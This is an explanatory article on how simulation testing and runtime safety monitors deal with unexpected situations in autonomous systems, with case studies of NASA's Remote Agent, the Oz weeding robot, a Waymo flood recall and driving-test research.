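# Simulation testing and runtime safety bags for unexpected situations in autonomous systems

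## Unexpected situations and the two measures against them

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out its own actions to reach a goal. Driverless cars, delivery robots and underwater vehicles are examples. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) write that such systems are hard to certify because they act with little or no human supervision, so their makers cannot count on a qualified person to deal safely with unusual situations.

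The main controller is the part of an autonomous system that plans and acts, and it is usually the most complicated part. *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems* (Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, LAAS-CNRS, Toulouse, 2004) lists its functions as planning (choosing and ordering actions), execution control (supervising actions as they run), situation recognition (working out the circumstances the system faces) and diagnosis (identifying what has gone wrong). Some systems also learn from earlier runs.

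The designers of a warehouse vehicle that carries loads among people might write its specification for dry concrete. If the vehicle then drives onto a wet floor, its wheels will have less grip than its route planner was designed for, even though nothing in the vehicle has broken.

Engineers have two main measures against such situations. Simulation testing repeatedly runs the system's software in a simulated environment before the machine goes to work, and evaluates each run. A safety bag is an independent monitor that blocks or overrides unsafe actions while the machine is working. Both belong to dependability, an older engineering discipline whose vocabulary helps explain how they differ.

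### Faults, errors and failures

A dependable system is one that people can justifiably trust to deliver its service. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), the field's standard glossary, defines correct service as service that implements the system's function, which is what the system is intended to do. A failure is a departure from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of an error.

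Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in the routine that computes the warehouse vehicle's speed. The mistake is a fault, which lies dormant until the routine runs and stores a speed that is too low. The wrong value is an error. If the vehicle then enters a bend too fast and hits a rack, it has failed. Many errors never lead to a failure, for instance because a new reading overwrites the wrong value in time. Faults also differ in origin. The programmer's mistake is a design fault, a worn brake is a physical fault, and a loader who enters the wrong weight causes an interaction fault.

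There are four ways to make a system dependable. Fault prevention keeps faults from being introduced. Fault removal reduces the number and severity of existing faults. Fault tolerance avoids failures while faults are present, and fault forecasting estimates how many faults remain and what consequences they are likely to have.

Simulation testing is mainly fault removal. A run ends badly, engineers trace the failure back through the error to the fault, and they repair it. (The proportion of bad runs also feeds into forecasting, though the inference from simulated runs to real ones needs care.)

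A safety bag is a form of fault tolerance, specifically tolerance of design faults. Installing a spare does not protect against these faults, because two copies of the same program contain the same mistake. Lussier and colleagues describe two alternatives. Engineers can keep the service going by building several versions separately from one specification and letting a decision procedure choose among their outputs. If they only need to limit the damage, they can catch a bad action early and stop it. A safety bag takes this second approach by intercepting the actions that other components request and rejecting those that break its safety rules.

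A safety bag gives up some of the service to avoid harm. If it stops a vehicle in an aisle, the vehicle is safe in the dependability sense, meaning that there are no catastrophic consequences for people or surroundings, but it is not reliable because it has not delivered its load.

The literature pairs the four means in two ways, and both separate simulation testing (removal) from safety bags (tolerance). Lussier and colleagues group prevention and removal as attempts to build a system without faults, and tolerance and forecasting as acceptance that some faults will remain. Avižienis and colleagues group prevention and tolerance as means of giving a system the ability to deliver trustworthy service, and removal and forecasting as means of giving people grounds for confidence in that ability. Passing a simulation test adds nothing to what the vehicle can do in operation, and having a safety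 bag is no evidence that the main controller works well.

### What the specification leaves out

This vocabulary doesn't fit the warehouse vehicle's wet floor well, because it is hard to say where the fault is. Lussier and colleagues dealt with this by classifying situations. Nominal situations are the normal ones. Adverse situations are conditions, inside or outside the system, that make correct operation harder. An adverse situation is unexpected if the system's specification doesn't explicitly include it.

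Here, a situation is "unexpected" if the specification does not mention it, regardless of how often it occurs. Most warehouse workers would expect a wet floor sooner or later because wet floors are common, but wet floors are still unexpected adverse situations if the specification omits them.

A further distinction concerns where the trouble comes from. Roboticists talk about robustness and computer engineers about fault tolerance, and the terms overlap badly (the Santa Fe Institute had collected seventeen definitions of robustness by the time the LAAS group wrote). The group proposed to keep "robustness" for adverse situations that come from an uncertain environment, such as a surprise obstacle or a change in the light, and "fault tolerance" for faults in the system's own resources, such as a flat tyre, a broken sensor or a software bug. Applied to the warehouse vehicle, the two distinctions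 give four cases:

| | Uncertain environment (robustness) | Faults in the vehicle's own resources (fault tolerance) |
|---|---|---|
| In the specification | A worker steps into the aisle | The laser scanner stops sending data |
| Not in the specification | The floor is wet | An update leaves the camera's clock running behind the scanner's |

The columns are not completely separate. For example, water on the floor may reflect the scanner's beam and make it detect an obstacle that is not there, which could be classed as either an environmental condition or a sensor fault. Lussier and colleagues concede that the distinction is not always easy to draw in practice, especially for input and output devices.

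A specification can be thought of as a table that lists situations on the left and permitted behaviour on the right. For each situation listed, an engineer can state in advance what the vehicle should do and then check whether it does. The wet floor is not in the table, so the vehicle has no entry to comply with or violate, and a promise of correct service there is meaningless. Avižienis and colleagues write that a service can also fail because its specification did not adequately describe the function. On their account, a vehicle that slides into a rack at a speed its specification allows has failed, although it violated nothing in the specification.

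The specification could include a general clause, such as "never injure anyone", that covers wet floors and everything else. Such a clause is useful, and safety bags depend on clauses like it. But it specifies an outcome without specifying which actions lead to it. A speed that is harmless on dry concrete may be dangerous on a wet floor. The designers can only show that the vehicle will satisfy the clause under the conditions they have considered.

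Writing a longer table does not help much either. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations, and the combinations matter. Hodge and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that creates a hazard only when other obstacles are in particular places. They add that designers may have incomplete knowledge of the operating environment, or none at all, when they design the system.

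Outside its specification, a system can only be held to acceptable service, which is a weaker standard than correct service. Designers define correct service beforehand, while acceptable service is what people afterwards judge to have been good enough in the circumstances. If the warehouse vehicle crept across the wet patch, touched nobody and delivered ten minutes late, most supervisors would accept that. If it stopped in front of a fire exit, they might not, and two supervisors might well disagree. The drawback is that nobody can certify a vehicle in advance against a judgement made afterwards.

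### The 2005 recommendation

If a system cannot deliver correct service in unexpected situations, designers can still try to make acceptable service likely and harmful service rare. For this purpose, the LAAS group recommended in 2005 intensive simulation testing before the system enters service and safety bags during operation. The group's paper of that year, *Fault Tolerance in Autonomous Systems*, traces the new dependability concerns to "decisional mechanisms", meaning the planning and reasoning software in the main controller. These mechanisms also allow the system to carry out complex missions in an uncertain environment, so leaving them out is unattractive.

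Decisional mechanisms can lead a main controller to produce a bad plan even if its programmers made no mistakes. Lussier and colleagues discussed three desirable properties of these mechanisms. A mechanism is sound if its conclusions are true under the system's assumptions, complete if it eventually reaches every true conclusion, and tractable if the time and memory it needs grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Many planning problems are NP-hard, which means that no known method solves all cases of them in polynomial time. Designers therefore use heuristics, shortcuts that usually work, and give up some soundness or completeness to get an answer while it is still useful. Neural networks generally have no proof of soundness or completeness.

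The wet floor adds a problem that better algorithms would not solve. Soundness holds only under the system's assumptions, and one of these was a dry floor. Even a perfect planner with a false assumption about grip will produce a route that is correct under its assumptions but leads to a collision with a rack.

Proofs about the main controller are limited, so engineers also have to test it, and simulation lets them do so many times without endangering anyone. Simulation can also cover some situations that the specification leaves out, because a program that varies the positions of people, the weight of the load and the lighting will produce combinations that nobody wrote down. However, the program cannot vary conditions that the simulator omits or holds fixed. If the simulator treats floor grip as a constant based on dry concrete, no number of runs will show how the controller behaves on a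 wet floor.

The safety bag is meant to protect against situations that the tests miss. Its rules describe dangerous states and actions, such as high speed close to a person, so it does not need to recognise the situation that led the main controller to request them. The LAAS group's robot architecture included such a component, the Request and Resource Checker. It checked each request passing from the plan to the hardware against the robot's current state and conditions the developers had set in advance, and rejected requests that broke those conditions. A checker with a limited set of explicit rules is far easier to examine thoroughly than a planner.

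A safety bag's rule about speed near people assumes that the vehicle can stop within a certain time, so on the wet floor the monitor may fail along with the planner. Relying on the safety bag alone is also impractical. If the main controller is poor, the monitor will interrupt it constantly and the loads won't get moved. Testing has to make the controller good enough that interventions are rare.

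### Known and unknown scenarios

The car industry reached a similar position. Its older standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctions and assumes that the systems' intended function is safe. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), drops that assumption. A vehicle that depends on sensors and complex algorithms can behave dangerously without any fault that ISO 26262 covers, for example because it perceives its surroundings wrongly. ISO 21448 also covers gaps in the specification. The 2021 draft of the standard mentions a system that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification left them out, and notes that engineers may or may not know of such a gap at any given time.

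The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) gives the numbering. Area 1 contains known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 known hazardous scenarios, area 3 unknown hazardous scenarios, and area 4 unknown scenarios that are not hazardous. The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3.

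The ISO scheme does not quite match the LAAS scheme. In the LAAS scheme, a wet floor that nobody thought of is an unexpected adverse situation whether or not the vehicle slides. In the ISO scheme, it belongs in area 3 if the vehicle slides and in area 4 if the tyres grip. The ISO areas also depend on what engineers know, while the LAAS classes depend on what they wrote into the specification.

ISO 21448 covers road vehicles, but Hodge and colleagues applied its areas to a simulated robot that has to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. When a simulated run reveals a layout the robot cannot handle, that layout moves from area 3 to area 2. Engineers can then move it to area 1 by training the navigation software further or adding a run-time safety monitor. This process can include both measures from 2005, since simulation finds the hazard and the monitor is one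 possible remedy.

Nobody can show that area 3 is empty, since its contents are by definition unknown. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard instead requires manufacturers to demonstrate that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets acceptance criteria set beforehand, and to keep monitoring their vehicles in the field. One example criterion in the ISO draft is an accident rate per kilometre derived from traffic statistics.

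A case from 2026 resembles that of the warehouse vehicle on the wet floor. The robotaxi company Waymo described it to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that it might not be able to cross, and drove on at reduced speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems. A final remedy was still under development on 11 May, according to NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026).

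Waymo's engineers almost certainly knew about flooding, since the car detected it. The car's response was inadequate on faster roads, which suggests that engineers can know a scenario in outline and still miss a hazard in its details. As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating where and when they were likely to meet a flooded fast road, rather than repairing the controller or adding a monitor. This approach suits hazards that a forecast or a map can locate in advance, but it is harder to use for hazards such as a leaking pipe above a warehouse aisle.

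## How a simulated test is built and judged

In a simulation test of the warehouse vehicle, the world would contain aisles, racks and workers, and each run would be one delivery. Engineers who want to simulate thousands of deliveries cannot lay out every warehouse by hand or watch every run, so they write one program that generates the worlds and another, called the test oracle, that decides whether each run passed or failed.

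### From a world model to a finished run

Building a simulated test starts with a world model, which describes everything that may vary between tests. It lists the elements of the world and the permitted ranges of their parameters, such as the width of an aisle or the walking speed of a worker. It also states constraints, for example that racks may not overlap.

A generator then creates a test case, usually in two stages. It first picks a valid set of parameter values, then uses them to build the detailed files that the simulator loads. *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots* (2015) recommends this split for robots that work with people, because solving for every detail at once would be a complex search problem. For example, the first stage might produce an abstract test in which a worker approaches, reaches out and then looks away, and the second would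 add the coordinates and timings.

Invalid test cases waste engineers' time. If the generator puts a rack across the loading bay, the vehicle fails to deliver, and an engineer has to work out that the vehicle wasn't at fault. The method in *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) avoids this by using the limits of a robot's motors to compute which starting positions the robot can reach, and sampling only from those.

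In software-in-the-loop testing, the real control software runs while a simulator replaces the machine and its surroundings. At each time step, the simulator computes what the sensors would pick up, the software responds with commands, and the simulator moves the vehicle accordingly. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, engineers also connect some of the real hardware, such as the onboard computer. This can expose problems with processor speed or memory that would not appear on a desktop computer, but the hardware is scarce and the test usually has to run in real time.

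The test platform should keep two logs of each run. The software's log records its commands, error reports and estimate of the vehicle's position. The simulator's log records the vehicle's true position and every contact between objects. By comparing the two, an engineer can see, for example, that the software placed the vehicle in the middle of an aisle when it was actually against a rack.

### Closed loops and recorded data

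Simulators are slow to run and expensive to build, so developers often test on recorded data first. They feed the software camera images from a real drive and compare its steering with the human driver's. Engineers call this an open-loop test, because the software's steering has no effect on the images it receives. If the software steers slightly too far right, the next image still comes from the middle of the lane, where the human driver kept the car. In a closed-loop test, the next image comes from slightly further right, and the next error adds to the last one.

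Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, measured how much this matters for three neural networks that steer a car from camera images. They generated 90 scenarios in a commercial simulator, enough to cover every pair of values of 32 attributes such as road shape and weather. Each network took both kinds of test in every scenario. In the open-loop test, it received a fixed sequence of simulated images and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, it steered the car and passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre. (The researchers chose 2.5 degrees because an error of that size takes a car travelling at 30 km/h about a metre off centre in 2.7 seconds.)

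| Network | Passed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only in open loop | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The two tests disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios. In 150 of the 152 disagreements, the open-loop test passed a network that then steered the car too far from the centre of its lane. In one such scenario, the steering error was below one degree in every image, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres off centre. The other two disagreements were borderline cases on short roads, which ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail.

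The exact percentages depend on the thresholds and the networks. Each network failed at least 72 of the 90 closed-loop tests, and better networks would have left fewer failures to miss. The direction of the disagreement is more informative, since it follows from the way errors accumulate. Because a closed-loop run took up to half an hour, Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions under which the faster test would be enough. None of the rules they found predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy.

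Better scoring can bring open-loop results closer to closed-loop ones. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving systems that had taken both kinds of test. The traditional open-loop score, the distance between the planned path and the human driver's path, had no significant correlation with closed-loop performance across seven systems. A newer score, which checks the planned path for collisions, road edges and progress, ranked eight systems in nearly the same order as the closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample is small, however, and some systems ranked differently in the two tests. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but it fell from third place on the newer score to fifth in the closed-loop test, where it lost points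 for driving too slowly.

Some simulators close the loop only partly. In *DriveE2E* (2025), the tested car receives images computed as it drives, while the other road users repeat the recorded movements of real ones. This makes their movements realistic, but they don't react to the tested car. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original driver did, the car behind may hit it, and the testers must decide whether to count the collision as a failure.

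### Deciding whether a run passed

In recorded data, the human driver's action serves as a reference answer, though an imperfect one. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives. In a closed loop, the vehicle soon reaches positions that no recording covers, so there is no reference answer. The warehouse vehicle might pass a pallet on either side, wait for a worker or take the next aisle, and all of these could be fine. A complete set of rules for choosing among them would amount to a second planner, which would make its own mistakes.

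Software engineers call this the oracle problem. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) says it is still a major bottleneck in testing automated driving. Testers usually work around it by checking a limited set of properties that every acceptable run should have, whichever plan the system chose.

The simplest property is an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout the run, such as "no collision". Other properties set a threshold on a measured quantity. According to *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics in Cost-Effective Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), simulated driving tests widely use an out-of-bounds measure, which fails a car that strays too far out of its lane. Threshold checks take little computation, but someone has to choose the threshold, and the out-of-bounds check will fail a car even if it left its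 lane to avoid a child.

Other checks apply only in certain phases of a mission. In *Model-based Test Generation for Robotic Software* (2016), a household robot that has taken food from the fridge must eventually bring it to the table. A small monitoring program for each requirement runs alongside the simulation. "Eventually" sets no time limit, and a robot still holding the food when the test ends might have delivered it a minute later, so in practice the oracle needs a deadline.

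Engineers can also compare related runs, a method called metamorphic testing. They change a test in a way whose effect they can predict, then check that the system's behaviour changes accordingly. If they rotate a drone's whole simulated world by 180 degrees, its route should rotate too. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) describes drone tests in which Lindvall and colleagues changed the world's geometry and conditions, exposing collisions and perception failures. *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to extract relations between changes and their expected effects from traffic rules, and three experts judged whether the results matched the rules.

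A metamorphic check is useful because it doesn't require a correct answer for either run, but for the same reason it can miss a fault that appears in both. For example, a check that the weather makes no difference will pass a car that ignores pedestrians in both sunshine and rain.

### Remote Agent

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent control its Deep Space 1 spacecraft. Ground staff gave it goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation. A planner turned the goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a diagnosis component looked for faults. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes how the team tested Remote Agent on six test beds before the flight.

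The cheapest test bed was an ordinary Unix workstation with a crude simulation of the spacecraft, which could run 35 times faster than real time. The two best were hardware-in-the-loop systems, which combined spare flight hardware with simulations. They ran in real time, and other teams on the mission also needed them. The Remote Agent team ran only ten tests in four weeks on one of them.

The team therefore ran about 600 different tests, nearly all on the cheap beds. It ran 269 planner tests on Unix, more than 300 tests on the next bed up in realism, and 22 on the three most realistic beds. It repeated the two large batches for each of six software releases. Remote Agent exchanged the same messages with the flight software on every bed, and the range of possible replies was the same, so the team expected its reactions to unusual replies to carry over to the more realistic beds. The team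 reserved the most realistic beds mainly for testing the expected mission, timing and resources.

*Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (Smith, Feather and Muscettola, 2000) describes how automated oracles judged the planner's output. One checked whether the planner had produced a plan within the time limit, and another checked the plan against requirements written in formal logic. The planner worked from a model of the spacecraft, and checking plans only against that model would have left mistakes in the model undetected. The team therefore wrote a separate set of requirements and had spacecraft engineers review them in English.

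Even with automation, a round of 289 cases took almost six working weeks. Running the tests and oracles took only about half a day of that. Updating the cases and tools after each change to the software took three weeks. Reviewing the results took another week and a half, because the oracles could detect that a plan was wrong or missing, but not why or whether several failures came from the same bug.

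The planner had no faults in flight, but the executive did. On the morning of 18 May, less than a day into the experiment, the ground team noticed that Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as planned. The programmers had left out a critical section, which keeps two parallel threads from interfering with each other. With unlucky timing, each thread waited for the other, and the plan stopped. According to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), the team had run the program about 3,000 times on Earth without seeing this failure.

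The failure was hard to produce in testing. The team varied the goals, the timing of faults and the replies from the flight software, but the deadlock depended on the order in which two threads happened to reach a few lines of code. A better oracle would not have helped, since anyone would have noticed a frozen plan on the ground.

Model checking is better suited to such errors because it systematically explores the possible orderings in a simplified model of the program. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that it found five concurrency errors early in development, and that the developers agreed testing would have missed them. However, it required a lot of manual modelling and did not cover all the code written later. According to *Model Checking Programs*, one of the errors it had found later reappeared in a neighbouring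 module and caused the deadlock in space.

The team wrote and tested a new six-hour scenario overnight. The mission's managers accepted it but refused to upload the repaired code because the code hadn't been tested enough. During the second run, a sensor message went missing between the flight software and Remote Agent, and the team never established why. The loss did no harm, and the experiment met all its objectives.

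### The weeding robot Oz

Remote Agent's team had a fairly precise description of the spacecraft, but a small company with a robot in a muddy field usually has much less to start from. *The virtual lands of Oz* describes how researchers at LAAS and the French company Naïo Technologies tested Oz, a 120-kilogram robot that weeds between rows of vegetables. The robot follows the rows with a laser scanner, and at the end of each row it uses two cameras to find red stakes that guide its U-turn.

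Naïo already had a software-in-the-loop simulator that ran Oz's real navigation code, about 151,000 lines. An accurate model of wheels on soil had proved too slow, so the simulator treated the wheels as plain cylinders and ignored friction with the ground. The engineers doubted that such a crude simulation could find much. They typically ran a single simulated mission as a quick check before taking the robot to a field.

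The LAAS researchers began with the world model. Their first version had more than 30 parameters, which they reduced to 15 in discussions with Naïo. The remaining parameters include the number of rows (one to three), the spacing between them, the roughness of the ground and the type of crop. Some of the cuts removed situations that Naïo considered too demanding, such as missing or misplaced stakes. The researchers encoded each test case as a string of parameter values and wrote a grammar that accepts only valid strings. For instance, a field with three rows must have exactly two spacings.

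The generator drew a valid string at random, without steering towards likely failures, and then built a random field to match it. For example, if the string specified a certain roughness, a noise function produced terrain with bumps of about that size, so the same string could yield many different fields.

There was no list of requirements for the oracle to check, so the researchers drew up eight checks with Naïo's experts, drawing on their earlier study of bugs in Mana, an experimental rough-terrain robot. Comparing related runs was unpromising because Mana had taken completely different routes in repeated runs of the same test.

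| Kind of check | What the oracle checked | Counted towards the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| Mission phase | The U-turn takes five to seven manoeuvres | Yes |
| Mission phase | The robot keeps a set distance from the crop row | No, a matter of performance |
| Mission phase | The robot weeds the rows in the right order | Yes |
| Movement threshold | Speed stays below a maximum | No, the simulator exaggerated speed downhill |
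| Catastrophic event | The robot hits nothing | Yes |
| Catastrophic event | The robot stays inside the field | Yes |
| Perception | The robot's estimate of its position is accurate enough | No, a matter of performance |
| Error report | The robot stops within a set distance after reporting an error | Yes |

Oz may give up its mission at any time and still pass the test, provided that it reports an error and stops safely.

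The researchers generated 80 fields and ran each one five times, which took about 24 hours. Of the 400 runs, 192 (48%) failed, although the same software had passed Naïo's quick check. Collisions were the most common failure, occurring in 35.5% of all runs. In 23 of the 80 fields, some of the five runs of the same mission passed and others failed. A developer who attempts a fix and reruns a failed case only once may therefore see it pass by chance.

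Meanwhile, Naïo held five half-day test sessions in real fields and recorded 23 navigation failures. The LAAS researchers did not see these results until they had analysed their own. *Testing an agriculture robot in virtual crop fields* (Waeselynck, Robert and colleagues, 2019) compares the two sets. One major problem with U-turns caused 65% of the field failures and 75% of the simulated ones. Naïo couldn't trace it to a specific fault and rewrote the whole U-turn function. In all, the problems reproduced in simulation accounted for 87% of the field failures.

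That figure slightly overstates how well the original oracle worked. In the field, Oz sometimes took several metres to line up with a new row and left the start unweeded. The simulated robot did the same, but the distance check did not count towards the verdict, so these runs could pass. The researchers rewrote the check to detect large deviations and monitor how quickly the distance changed. They applied it to the saved logs and found the problem without any new runs. They also found a variant that nobody had reported from the field, in which the robot weeded the wrong side of a row for three metres.

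The simulation revealed one previously unknown fault. During U-turns, Oz sometimes swung beyond the 1.5-metre margin around the field. This may have happened in the real fields too, but the operators had not measured the turns. Naïo confirmed the fault and changed the robot's conditions of use to leave more room for turning.

Two real-world problems never appeared in the simulator. In one, flaws in the camera images made a single stake look like two. The simulated images were too clean for this to happen. In the other, Oz skidded and stopped outside the field. The simulator did not model ground friction, so it could hardly reproduce this. Newer tools can vary more of these conditions. *AgriGen* (2026) generates photorealistic crop fields and randomises lighting, terrain and physical properties.

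Some failures came from the simulator itself. A bug in the simulation scripts sometimes made the simulated robots stop too late after reporting an error. The excessive speeds on downhill slopes occurred because the simplified physics left out engine braking. The 48% failure rate is a poor estimate of how often Oz would fail at work, because of the late stops and because the simulated ground was rougher than real fields. The researchers did not have time to review every failed run with Naïo, so some failures may have had other causes.

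Naïo later replaced this simulator, which was hard for a small company to maintain, with a lighter one it built itself. The company now runs a varied set of simulated missions instead of a single mission.

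## Searching for failures

The generator for Oz drew its fields at random, which was enough to find failures because the robot failed in nearly half of the runs. Random drawing becomes slow once engineers have fixed the common faults. The 400 Oz runs took about a day, so at that pace a failure that occurs in one run out of 10,000 would appear about once every 25 days.

Many random runs also test very little. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car merging onto a main road while another car approaches along that road, both at the same constant speed. Suppose the two can collide only if both are within five metres of the merging point at once, so their starting distances from that point must differ by no more than ten metres. If a generator draws each distance at random between 0 and 200 metres, only about one run in ten meets this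 condition. In the other nine, the merging car passes the test even if its software ignores the other car.

The alternatives all start from a description of what may vary. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of description. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "the car drives fast on a straight road". A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a speed between 10 and 20 metres per second. A concrete scenario gives exact values, such as 15 metres per second. Engineers write the logical scenario, which becomes the search space, and then need a good way to pick concrete scenarios from it.

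### Covering types of situation

To spread tests out, engineers can divide the search space into types of situation and generate tests until most types have at least one. The share of types tested is called situation coverage.

Software testers more often measure how much of the code or how many of the requirements their tests have exercised. Neither measure helps find omissions. If a car's designers never thought about overtaking an extra-wide vehicle, there may be no code or requirement for that situation. A list of situations drawn up separately from the software is more likely to include it.

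Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, compared this approach with random generation. Their simple simulated car had to find a target in a road network while avoiding parked and moving cars. They classified each map by three distances: from the car's start to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the last junction to the target. They divided each distance into six bands, which gave 216 types of map. The coverage generator drew maps at random but ran a map only if its type had not come up before. The random generator ran every map it drew, with the same amount of computing time.

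To measure the results, the researchers put seven faults into the car's software, one at a time. One fault halved the distance at which the car could detect road markings. The table gives averages over five repetitions.

| | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Situation types covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Seeded faults found, out of seven | 7 | 7 |
| Faults revealed by an average map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
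| Maps that revealed all seven faults | about 27% | about 20% |

Doubling the coverage made little difference. Random generation produced more fault-revealing runs in total (roughly 980 against 860) because it ran more maps in the same time. The guided maps did best on two faults that appear only when the car overtakes. These maps had longer routes, which gave the car more chances to overtake, so a generator that simply favoured long routes might have done as well.

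Hawkins and Alexander attribute the small gain partly to their choice of faults. The car's software had so many bugs of its own that about a third of runs included an accident with no seeded fault. They therefore had to use faults that were easy to trigger, and random testing finds those easily too. They expect coverage to help more with mature software and subtler faults. This is plausible, but their experiment could not show it.

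One test per type of situation is enough only if the software behaves similarly in all situations of that type. The researchers defined the types by three distances, mainly because these were easy to implement. The distances leave out much, such as what the other cars are doing. In a further set of runs, differences in coverage accounted for only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed faults.

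### Falsification

Falsification uses the outcomes of earlier runs, which a coverage-guided generator does not. If the vehicle nearly hit someone in the last run, a similar run is probably worth trying. Engineers turn a requirement into a number that is positive when a run satisfies the requirement and negative when the run violates it. An optimiser then varies the scenario to make the number as low as possible.

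Suppose the warehouse vehicle must stay at least 0.5 metres away from people. The margin is the smallest distance between the vehicle and a person during the run, minus 0.5 metres. The vehicle drives at 2 metres per second towards a crossing 10 metres away, while a worker hidden behind a rack walks towards the same crossing, at right angles to the vehicle's path, from 6 metres away. If neither reacts and both are treated as points, the smallest distance between them is |10w − 12| / √(4 + w²) metres, where w is the worker's walking speed in metres per second.

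| Walking speed (m/s) | Least distance (m) | Margin (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.86 | +1.36 |
| 1.0 | 0.89 | +0.39 |
| 1.1 | 0.44 | −0.06 |

An oracle that reports only "pass" or "fail" would give the same result for the first two runs, so the optimiser would have no direction to search in. The margin shows that a slightly faster worker brings the two closer together, and the third run violates the requirement. With a real controller that brakes and swerves, no such formula exists, so the optimiser has to run the simulator for every value.

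Zhong and colleagues list several kinds of optimiser. Evolutionary algorithms, the most common in their list, combine and alter the parameter values of the most dangerous runs so far. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next run. None of these methods is guaranteed to find the lowest margin. Combining two dangerous scenarios may produce a harmless one, and an optimiser may settle on a near miss when there is a collision elsewhere in the search space.

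The search also depends heavily on what the number measures. If it measures only distance, a worker standing next to a parked robot appears to be in danger. *Testing Robot System Safety by creating Hazardous Human Worker Behavior in Simulation* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) used a more careful measure for a workplace shared by a person, a robot arm and a transport vehicle. Risk is zero while a robot moves slowly, typically below 0.25 metres per second. If it moves faster without touching the worker, the risk is e^(−d), where d is the distance in metres, so it rises towards 1 as the two get closer. If it hits the worker, the risk is 1 plus the collision force divided by the permitted force. The researchers counted any risk above 1.7 as unsafe, so maximising the risk is the same as minimising a margin of 1.7 minus the risk.

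The search varied the worker's behaviour. Normally, the worker walks to a storage station, picks up a part, waits for the transport vehicle to pass, walks back, puts the part down and waits again. Filling these six steps with any combination of walking, picking up, putting down and waiting gives 4,096 sequences. A preliminary check removed the impossible ones, such as putting down a part that the worker is not holding, and left 266. The search first simulated sequences at normal walking speed, starting with those closest to the normal routine. It then adjusted the walking speed and the position of the part in the riskiest sequences to increase the risk.

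The researchers had deliberately built flaws into the workplace's safety measures. With 500 simulation runs, the search found an average of 34 hazardous sequences, compared with 26.7 for random sampling. With 300 runs it had no advantage (16.9 against 17.2), probably because it reserved 60% of its runs for the first stage. It could therefore try only 180 of the 266 sequences and had only 120 runs left for adjusting them. A variant that chose sequences at random, favoring riskier ones, did worse than random sampling with both 300 and 500 runs because it wasted runs on sequences with little potential for harm.

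An optimiser searching for collisions will also find ones that no driver could avoid. AV-Fuzzer, for example, searches for dangerous manoeuvres by the cars around the tested one. In 2025, Li and colleagues cited a manual analysis of 192 accidents it had produced, which found other vehicles responsible for 151. Another vehicle can be responsible for an accident that the tested car could have avoided, so engineers have to check whether the tested car had a safe option before discarding any of the 151.

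Searches also find the same failures repeatedly. Another tool, DoppelTest, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The rest differed only in objects that did not affect the tested car's decisions. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how many faults a search has found, and without statistical correction it cannot be used to estimate how often the system would fail in real use.

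The requirement can be any rule that a program can evaluate during a run, including the rules of a safety bag. It need not concern people or collisions.

### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification may return an unlikely failure, such as a collision that requires a worker to change direction six times in ten seconds. Engineers would usually rather find the most likely failures. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to search for these, and applied it to airborne collision-avoidance systems in 2015.

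The method treats everything random in the simulation, such as sensor noise or a pilot's manoeuvres, as the actions of an adversary. At each time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance and the simulator advances. Through reinforcement learning, the adversary tries many actions and comes to favour those that earn more reward.

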